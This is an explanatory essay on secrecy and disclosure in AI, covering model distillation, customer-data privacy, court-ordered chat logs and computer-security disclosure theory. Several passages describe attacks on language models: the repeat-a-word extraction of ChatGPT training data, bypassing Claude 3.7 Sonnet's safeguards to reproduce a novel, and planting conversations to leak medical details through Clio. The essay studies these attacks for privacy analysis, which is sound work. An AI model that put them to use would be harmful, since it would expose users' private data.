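The most serious account of the problem is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), published on 8 September 2026. The three US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get round geographical restrictions, and used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also say DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves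 out the cost of the distilled data.

A US official similarly told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and have something at stake. American officials are tightening controls on chip exports and would like it to be true that Chinese companies could not have come so far alone, while Chinese developers want credit for their work.

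The evidence that Chinese companies distil American models is strong, because Chinese researchers describe doing it in their own papers. It is less clear how much distillation helped. The agencies describe what the companies collected, but the volume of text does not show how much it improved the models trained on it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Some of the agencies' claims are also hard to reconcile with release dates. They say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Both American models came out after that period, and months after the first R1, so they can only have helped with later versions.

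A good test would be to train the same student twice, once with the American answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the Chinese developers can do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. The known examples suggest that distillation needs a capable student. The Shanghai researchers started from a large, already trained Qwen model, and according to the Reuters investigation, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. Calling distillation the main reason may therefore be too strong, though it could still be a large factor.

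Distillation also makes the student model dependent on its teacher. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting the practice. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese models with public weights, though the Chinese developers chose to release those weights.

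The agencies want American companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use and share what they find. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. That could work against a rival, but an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing it. None of the three measures depends on keeping a model's size, computing power or data sources secret. A distiller doesn't need that information, because it trains on the answers it buys from the company.

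### Which secrets last?

Secrecy does not protect information for long if rivals can work it out by using the product. They can start imitating the skills a model shows in its answers on the day it is released, and finding GPT-3.5's width cost only a few hundred dollars. Withholding such facts may still hinder rivals, especially if they can combine them with other information, as Google fears. But it hinders customers and researchers more, since they lack a competitor's budget and motive to uncover the facts themselves.

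Training methods probably stay secret longer. A model's answers may show that it is good at mathematics without revealing which of several hundred experiments made it so. An employee who knows the method can still leave for another company, and the xAI case suggests that the former employer will struggle to prove a leak in court. The record of failed experiments may stay secret longest, because the finished product doesn't reveal it and no departing engineer can remember all of it. Training methods and records of failed experiments are both good candidates for trade secret protection.

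Even if a company keeps a model's weights secret, they lose value as better models appear, as do most facts about the model. Carlini and colleagues published the widths of ada and babbage, explaining that the disclosure could do no harm because OpenAI had retired the models. By the same reasoning, a company could publish a model's size and computing power when it withdraws the model from sale.

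## When does protecting customer data require secrecy?

Customers' data need longer protection than most trade secrets. A company can safely publish a model's size once it retires the model, but a customer's medical history may still be embarrassing in twenty years. The prompts, files and answers need protecting, as does anything that shows whose they are. These are separate from the company's practices, such as how long it keeps conversations, whether it trains models on them, who may read them and which other firms receive copies.

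A company can usually disclose its data practices without identifying anyone. For instance, California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to say whether their training data include personal information, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't reveal whose information it is.

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had still discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances.

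### How a model can expose its training data

If a company trains a model on customers' conversations, the model may repeat some of them. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next word in the training text. When a passage appears many times, the model may learn the exact sequence, and someone who supplies the opening words can then get the rest.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot. The researchers asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200, the researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched existing text word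 for word. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

Later models memorise too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. GPT-4.1 produced only 4% before refusing to continue. These figures overstate the danger to an ordinary customer, because the training data contains many copies and extracts of a bestseller, whereas a contract that one customer typed in would normally appear once. But they also suggest that refusals and filters provide some of the protection, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the filters.

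Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. It does harm when membership is itself secret, as when a model was trained on the files of an HIV clinic. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) trained imitations of a target model to learn how to recognize that extra confidence. Against models trained on shopping records, their median accuracy was 94% for those built with Google's service and 74% for those built with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

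Those were small models trained many times on the same few thousand records. A large language model may train on a given page only once, among trillions of words, which makes that page harder to detect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on language models of up to a billion weights. In realistic conditions, the attack ranked a text from the training set above one from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average record is therefore fairly safe, but the most unusual ones may not be.

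Some systems explain a decision by showing the past cases that influenced it most, which can expose the people in those cases. If a hospital's software showed three former patients' records with every risk score, someone who submitted 1,000 well-chosen queries might collect up to 3,000 records. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, used such explanations to reconstruct significant parts of a training set, and found that minorities and unusual cases were the most exposed. Explanations that only listed the influential factors, such as age or blood pressure, were about as revealing as the model's ordinary predictions. A hospital can therefore explain its scores without showing other patients' records.

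Publishing the training data exposes people most, because nobody then needs an attack to find their personal details. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that anyone can search an open dataset for such details, and that methods for removing them beforehand are imperfect. Some otherwise open developers now publish most of their data and withhold the rest.

### Why removing names often fails

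In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers. It had replaced each username with a number. Within days, reporters at The New York Times identified user 4417749 as a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it.

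Netflix made a similar mistake the same year, when it released 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Very few people rate the same eight films in the same weeks, even if many have seen each one. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, calculated that eight dated ratings could single out 99% of the subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They then compared the file with public reviews on the film site IMDb and found records that almost certainly belonged to two of the reviewers.

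Language models have made it easier to identify people from anonymized text. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to ordinary AI models that could search the web. The models linked six of these interviews to specific published research, and so to its authors. The interviewees had agreed to publication. A user's private chats would contain far more clues, so an AI company that wants to publish anything drawn from them needs a better method than deleting names.

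### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a number on how much a release can reveal about any one person. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. Take a procedure *M* that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into an output, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

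Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Here e is about 2.718, and the publisher chooses the number ε (epsilon). The inequality means that adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. When ε is small, the results look almost the same whether or not that person took part.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a woman's record is in a dataset, and the publisher uses ε = 1. The observer's odds start at 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. The published result can multiply those odds by at most 2.718, which gives about 0.0275. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.0275 ÷ 1.0275 is about 2.7%. The observer can't become more certain than that, however clever the analysis and whatever else the observer knows about her. Larger values of ε protect much less:

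| ε | Highest probability the observer can reach, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

A company that wants to publish how many users asked about divorce last month can apply differential privacy by counting each user once and adding a random number to the total. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, this typically changes the total by about one, which hardly affects a count of 4,000. Training a model with differential privacy is harder. The developer limits how far any one example can shift the weights and adds noise to every adjustment, which also interferes with what the model is supposed to learn.

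Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much performance a model can lose when it is trained with a privacy guarantee. It has a billion weights, and Google trained it from scratch with an ε of at most 2 and a very small allowance for failure. Google found no sign of memorised passages, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person, so for someone whose writing filled three sequences, the bound is an ε of about 6. The table shows how much weaker that is.

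A company using differential privacy can publish its code, its ε and the unit it protects without weakening the guarantee, provided it keeps the original data and the random numbers secret. A claim of differential privacy is worth little without the code, ε and unit, since even a weak guarantee, such as an ε of 10, satisfies the definition.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A court may need the conversations themselves, not just statistics about them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for training models on its articles, and other news organisations joined in. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI says the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

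Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from which it would remove personal details. The plaintiffs accepted, but in October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, she asked why OpenAI had paid to remove personal details from all 20 million logs if it never meant to produce them.

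OpenAI objected publicly as well as in court, pointing out in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, some for very personal matters. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He accepted that three safeguards protected users well enough: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, OpenAI had removed personal details, and a protective order restricted how the plaintiffs could use what remained. He also found that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles were relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people normally do with ChatGPT.

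OpenAI's privacy argument has some merit. As the AOL case showed, a conversation without a name can still identify its author, and the users had no say. But OpenAI's alternative would have let it choose the search terms, and the plaintiffs could not have checked what the search missed. The court chose selective disclosure, in which a limited group of people may examine the logs for one purpose and a judge can punish them for misuse. This is much safer than publishing the same text.

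The sample of chats covered by the order, which ran from December 2022 to November 2024, also left out ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Business customers and those who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore received the chats of ordinary users, but not those of the firms that had been promised the most confidentiality.

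OpenAI says it has complied (OpenAI, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*). In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A company spokesman calls the allegations "blatantly false" and repeats that OpenAI is defending its users' privacy (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

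If the accusation about the tools is true, privacy cannot excuse OpenAI's conduct, because the existence of a search tool is a fact about OpenAI, not about any user. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Contractors who read chats

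While OpenAI was resisting the newspapers' lawyers, it was paying hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. The news site 404 Media described the programme, Project Lily, in September 2026, and *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the site's findings. The contractors don't see usernames, but they may see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates how the person has used the chatbot before and where they may live. OpenAI runs the text through a filter to remove personal information, but warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers.

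404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Google states in its Gemini chatbot that people review some saved chats. Anthropic told reporters that it reviews chats only from users who have switched on a setting.

Two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In October another proposed class action accused OpenAI of training its models on children's chats without valid consent (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*). Both sets of claims are still allegations.

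Human review has a legitimate purpose, since a company can't easily tell whether its chatbot gives good advice unless someone reads it. Telling users about the review would not have exposed any conversations, and Google's notice suggests that it would not have revealed a valuable OpenAI secret either. More likely, some users would have typed less or opted out, but they are entitled to make that choice.

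European law may have required OpenAI to tell users about the human review. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a banking agency had passed people's comments, without their names, to a consultancy. It held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. Constantin argues that OpenAI had the same duty. On that view, removing usernames makes human review safer for users, but the company must still tell them about it.

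### Did unpublished research reach Claude?

Customers sometimes want to know what happened to a particular set of data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, reports that the company's AI agents found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes occur in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a long series of repeated DNA.

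Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its work but had shared some of it with Claude while using the model to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations, according to a New York Times story that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had guided the search more than the company suggested.

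Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reviews the published accounts and finds no evidence that settles the matter.

Independent discovery is quite possible. The agents searched large DNA databases, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many researchers already knew about such systems. Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), cites session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and noticed the odd repeats. The transcripts are good evidence of what Claude did during the search, but weaker evidence about whether it had read about the repeats in training, because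 a model that had would also be quicker to notice them.

Anthropic could do more to answer Mestre without publishing any customer's conversations. His team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", a word that would rarely appear in this context elsewhere. An independent examiner could search the training data for that word and, with the team's permission, for passages from its chats. The examiner could also check the access records to see who had opened those chats. Finding nothing would not rule out a paraphrase, but it would make the denial much more convincing. Customer confidentiality is also no reason for Anthropic to withhold the transcripts of its own agents' search.

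Without such a check, Mestre has only the company's word, which he decided was not enough. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he is giving up Claude altogether. A company that respects confidentiality but can't prove it may therefore lose customers.

### Keeping no records

Some business customers avoid these problems with a zero-retention contract, under which the AI company deletes each prompt and answer as soon as it has processed them. Nobody can leak, read or train on deleted text, and a court can't order the company to produce it. In 2025, the judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, but customers with zero-retention agreements were exempt. Some companies saw the order as a possible breach of their contracts with OpenAI, according to The Decoder.

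The disadvantage of keeping no records is that the supplier can't look up what happened if a model gives a hospital dangerous advice. If a customer suspects that the supplier secretly kept its data, an empty log can't confirm or rule that out. Outsiders can sometimes check how a system handles data by running it on secure hardware, but most customers rely on the contract.

Misuse is also harder to detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes people who stole business customers' login details and used them to misuse Anthropic's models. These thieves are difficult to catch unless someone monitors the traffic for abnormal behaviour, and their victims include the customers whose privacy the contract protects.

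Anthropic proposes storing the records in cloud storage that the customer controls and running its misuse detection there. It developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers get zero retention on its Fable 5 and 5.1 models. The arrangement preserves evidence without giving Anthropic a permanent copy. Its value will depend partly on whether a customer who is misusing the model can delete the records before anyone looks at them.

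### Reporting on use in aggregate

The public has an interest in how people use AI, and no claim on anyone's conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio to publish the first without the second. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
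2. Software groups summaries that have similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups that contain too few users or conversations.
4. A model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person.

Clio shows staff a description of each group of chats, such as "help with tax returns", and the group's size, so they don't need to read the chats. On invented conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In a million real conversations with Claude, the largest group, just over 10%, concerned building websites and mobile apps.

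Clio's safeguards are sensible, but they don't mathematically guarantee privacy. *Cliopatra* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants conversations designed to be grouped with a target's and to draw the target's details into the group's description. In tests on invented medical chats, an attacker who knew a patient's basic demographics and one symptom obtained the patient's medical history 39% of the time. The final check by a model often missed the leak.

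Differential privacy can close this gap. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) groups conversations with a differentially private method and describes each group with keywords that are also chosen privately. No one conversation can then have much influence on the published description, so an attacker gains little by planting others around it. The descriptions are less specific than Clio's, and the added noise may hide rare uses. That loss is usually acceptable in a public report on what millions of people do with a chatbot, but not in an investigation of a handful of people building a weapon, where someone will have to read the conversations.

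## What does computer security show about hiding how a system works?

AI companies also say that disclosure would teach attackers how to break their systems. Since the nineteenth century, security specialists have argued over whether disclosure helps attackers, first with ciphers and later with software. For software, they have also measured what happens when a weakness becomes public.

### Why the key is secret and the design is not

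Kerckhoffs set six requirements for military ciphers. One, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Hall and colleagues recount that the mathematician Claude Shannon later reduced it to a maxim, "The enemy knows the system being used".

A cipher still needs one secret, the key. In a very simple cipher, the design might be to move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and the key would be that number. Real ciphers have far more possible keys than anyone could try.

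The key can be the secret because it is easy to replace. An army that loses a key can choose another the same day, and the enemy can read only the messages sent under the old one. Replacing a secret design means inventing a new cipher, building new machines and getting them to every unit. A design is also harder to keep secret because everyone who makes, repairs or captures a machine can study it, whereas each pair of correspondents can have their own key.

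Hiding a system's design may still slow an attacker somewhat, but it is a poor main protection. A designer who relies on secrecy has less reason to look for mistakes, which weaken the system even if no one has published an attack on it. Customers also can't tell whether a hidden design is strong.

The MIFARE Classic, a contactless card used to open office doors and pay fares on London's transport network, relied on a cipher that its maker, NXP, kept secret. In 2007 and 2008 Karsten Nohl and colleagues polished the card's chip away layer by layer, photographed the circuits through a microscope and worked out the cipher from the pictures. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands also reconstructed it. After one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader, they could calculate the secret key in under a second on an ordinary computer. NXP sued to stop them from publishing and lost.

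The cipher had stayed secret for about fourteen years, which is a real benefit. But by the time it became known, hundreds of millions of cards were in use, and the only way to change the cipher was to replace them.

### Does openness help attackers or defenders more?

People who favour publishing source code, the human-readable text of a program, say that more readers will find more flaws. Opponents reply that criminals will find more flaws too. Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, showed that under the standard model of how testers find bugs, the two effects cancel exactly.

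Suppose a program contains many bugs, and any one test has a small probability ε of revealing a given bug. After *t* tests, the chance that nobody has found that bug is about e^(−εt). Testers fix each bug they find. Security depends on *E*, the rate at which further tests, including an attacker's, expose the remaining bugs.

Rare bugs greatly outnumber common ones in a large program. In Anderson's solution, the number of bugs with a probability near ε is about *K*/ε, where *K* is larger for worse code. To find *E*, multiply each bug's probability of showing itself by the chance that it is still there, and add up the results for all the bugs:

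*E* = ∫ ε × (*K*/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = *K* ∫ e^(−εt) dε = *K*/*t*

Doubling the amount of testing halves the likelihood of the next failure. Engineers had already found in practice that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing if it is to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

Now suppose the company hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. Each bug's probability of showing itself falls from ε to ε/λ, for attackers and testers alike:

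*E* = ∫ (ε/λ) × (*K*/ε) × e^(−εt/λ) dε = (*K*/λ) × (λ/*t*) = *K*/*t*

Attackers are λ times less likely to find any given bug, but testers have left more bugs to find, so an attacker's overall chance of finding one doesn't depend on λ.

The cancellation depends on both sides having the same access. The table assumes 10,000 hours of testing, *K* = 1 and λ = 5.

| Did testers have the source code? | Do attackers have it? | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
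|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10,000 hours |
| No | No | 10,000 hours |
| Yes | No | 50,000 hours |
| No | Yes | 2,000 hours |

A company that keeps its code secret hopes for 50,000 hours, but Anderson doubts that it will usually get them. A few dozen employees may test a product with the source code, but tens of thousands of outside users then try it without the code. Their combined effort soon outweighs that of the employees, even if λ is as high as 100. The same algebra gives a worst case of 2,000 hours, when a company relies on outside testers who can't see the code and a thief then steals the code.

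### What breaks the tie

Anderson's theorem still allows openness to make a difference in practice. In a later version of the paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he compares the theorem to an economic result that every well-behaved auction raises the same amount of money. Real auctions differ enormously, and the auction theorem is useful for finding out why. Anderson's theorem assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random and that the vendor fixes each one immediately.

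Vendors often don't fix bugs immediately. IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported it. Anderson's team gave one company nine months' notice of a flaw, and the company spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame. Customers also delay installing updates, because an update may break something else. Until a fix is installed, publishing the flaw helps attackers more than defenders. Flaws in language models are even less likely to be fixed immediately, because there is no single faulty line to correct.

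Bugs are not always independent either, because finding one can lead to others. Banks protect cash machine PINs with special processors, which had existed for about 20 years when Anderson wrote. Some of the manuals were online, but hardly anyone outside the payment industry had read them, and this obscurity let flaws accumulate. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

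In February 2003, Citibank asked a court to stop people from reporting flaws that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses. The three published their attacks just before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

When a system has a very large number of rare bugs, the attacker has the advantage, whether the system is open or closed. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who then spends a million hours testing has about one chance in a thousand of finding the same bug.

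Programmers may also write and test code more carefully if they expect strangers to read it. Anderson notes that Windows and its open-source rival Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year in the early 2000s, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. By the formula, that extra use should have made Windows 10 to 20 times as reliable, so he infers that Linux had better code, better testing or both. This is weak evidence, because the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Hall and colleagues repeat the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix bugs promptly.

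### How often can the attacker try?

Armies, unlike cryptographers, favor secrecy, as in the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships." Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains how both can be right. He asks whether a disclosure would help attackers much and whether it would help defenders much. The answers give four cases, each named after a setting where it is typical.

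| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain: publishing changes little | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: weigh the two, and tell defenders selectively if possible |

Disclosing how a defence works helps attackers less if they would soon have found out anyway. That depends on how often they can attack, how much they learn each time and whether they share what they learn. A hidden minefield may destroy the first column of troops that crosses it, and the survivors can't easily try again. But someone who attacks a mass-market program can buy a copy, test attacks on it repeatedly and post the results for others. If each attempt has a 1% chance of exposing a hidden defence, the defence has a 99% chance of staying hidden after one attempt but less than a 1%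 chance after 500. Swire places firewalls, mass-market software and encryption among the systems where disclosure helps attackers less, because attackers can probe them easily and repeatedly.

Swire found an exception while arguing with the security researcher Dave Aitel, who claimed on the Full Disclosure mailing list that an attacker can run any program as many times as an attack requires (Aitel, 2004). Swire replied that this isn't true of a program on somebody else's computer, which the attacker may not be able to access continuously. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) mentions surveillance as another case in which secrecy keeps working. A suspect who doesn't know about a wiretap learns nothing about it from each call.

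Whether disclosure helps defenders depends on whether they can act on it. An army can change its procedures by sending an order to every unit, so it gains little from telling the public. A software company can't order its millions of customers to install a repair, so it has to announce the repair, even though it can't tell the honest customers without also telling the others. Swire would never publish passwords, private keys or the combination of a safe, which would help a thief without teaching anyone how to improve security.

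Swire's model uses only "high" and "low", not numbers. It is useful because it shows that an argument for secrecy has to be based on facts about the particular attackers and defenders.

### What happens when a flaw becomes public

Researchers who find a flaw can publish everything immediately (full disclosure), or tell the vendor first and publish after allowing time for a repair (coordinated disclosure). According to Hall and colleagues, most of the security community now favours telling people in stages, with publication at the end. The threat of publication matters because a vendor that expects a flaw to stay secret may never pay to fix it.

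*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested whether vendors fix flaws faster once the flaws are made public. It combined records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and the security site SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times its previous level. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, an increase to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones.

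It is uncertain how much public disclosure speeds up patching, because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 and found that, in a simple comparison, public flaws took longer to patch than privately reported ones. This is probably because researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After allowing for severity, the blog estimated that private reporting made patches 35% slower on average, but only about 13% slower for severe flaws. A revised model put the average at 63%, but neither model fitted the data well.

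Publication also brings more attacks. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study, presented in 2012, of attacks that began before the flaw they exploited became public. The researchers started from a list of known flaws and identified malicious files that exploited them. They then searched for those files in download records from 11 million Windows computers, whose owners had agreed to share data with the security company Symantec. If a malicious file had appeared before the flaw became public, attackers must have already known about the flaw.

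A study of 11 million computers found 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to attacks of this kind. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and one had lasted 30 months. These are minimum figures because the records began only in February 2008. Before disclosure, 15 of the flaws had each been used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

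Both sides can cite these results. Secrecy did not protect the people skilled attackers targeted, and it kept them from knowing they were in danger. But it did protect nearly everyone else from less skilled attackers, who waited for others to find the flaw. The sample can't show how often secrecy works completely, because it contains only flaws that attackers had found and that later became public. It also misses attacks through web pages and documents that leave no suspicious program file.

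Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that were fully disclosed with attacks on flaws disclosed through coordination. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms, according to their article for the LSE's business blog. Full disclosure brought the first attacks sooner and spread them to more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, which suggests that firms put their defences in place faster. These findings do not contradict the 100,000-fold increase, because Bilge and Dumitras compared the periods before and after publication, not two routes to publication.

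A patch can reveal a flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a flaw that had not been public, then gradually declined. Patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. A vendor that patches a flaw quietly therefore doesn't keep it secret from attackers for long, and customers who weren't told of the danger have less reason to install the patch quickly.

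The most sceptical position is that some flaws are better left alone. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, doubted that finding and fixing flaws makes software much safer. As Anderson summarises the argument, a patched program is hardly any safer because it still has many other flaws, while an unpatched one becomes trivial to attack. The argument holds only if criminals are unlikely to find the same flaw themselves.

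Recent figures suggest that attackers often find flaws first. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* repeats an estimate by the security company VulnCheck that attackers had exploited 29% of the flaws in its 2025 data on or before the day each flaw was published, up from 24% in 2024. These percentages cover only flaws known to have been exploited, so they don't mean that criminals know about 29% of all flaws. But a vendor still can't assume a flaw is safe just because nobody has announced it.

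### What AI has changed

Software companies can keep how a program works secret partly because it takes so much work to recover. A company writes a program as source code, and a tool called a compiler turns this into instructions for the machine. The compiler discards the comments and most of the names that make the source code readable, and customers receive only the instructions. Decompilation means working backwards from those instructions to source code that produces the same program. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, describes it as historically "a brutally difficult, time consuming task", and volunteers used to spend years on a single video game.

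By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to decompile games. On 15 October decomp.dev, one of the biggest sites for the hobby, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (VGC, 2026) also mentions complaints that "bad actors" were abusing the reconstructed code. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that other groups have given up too.

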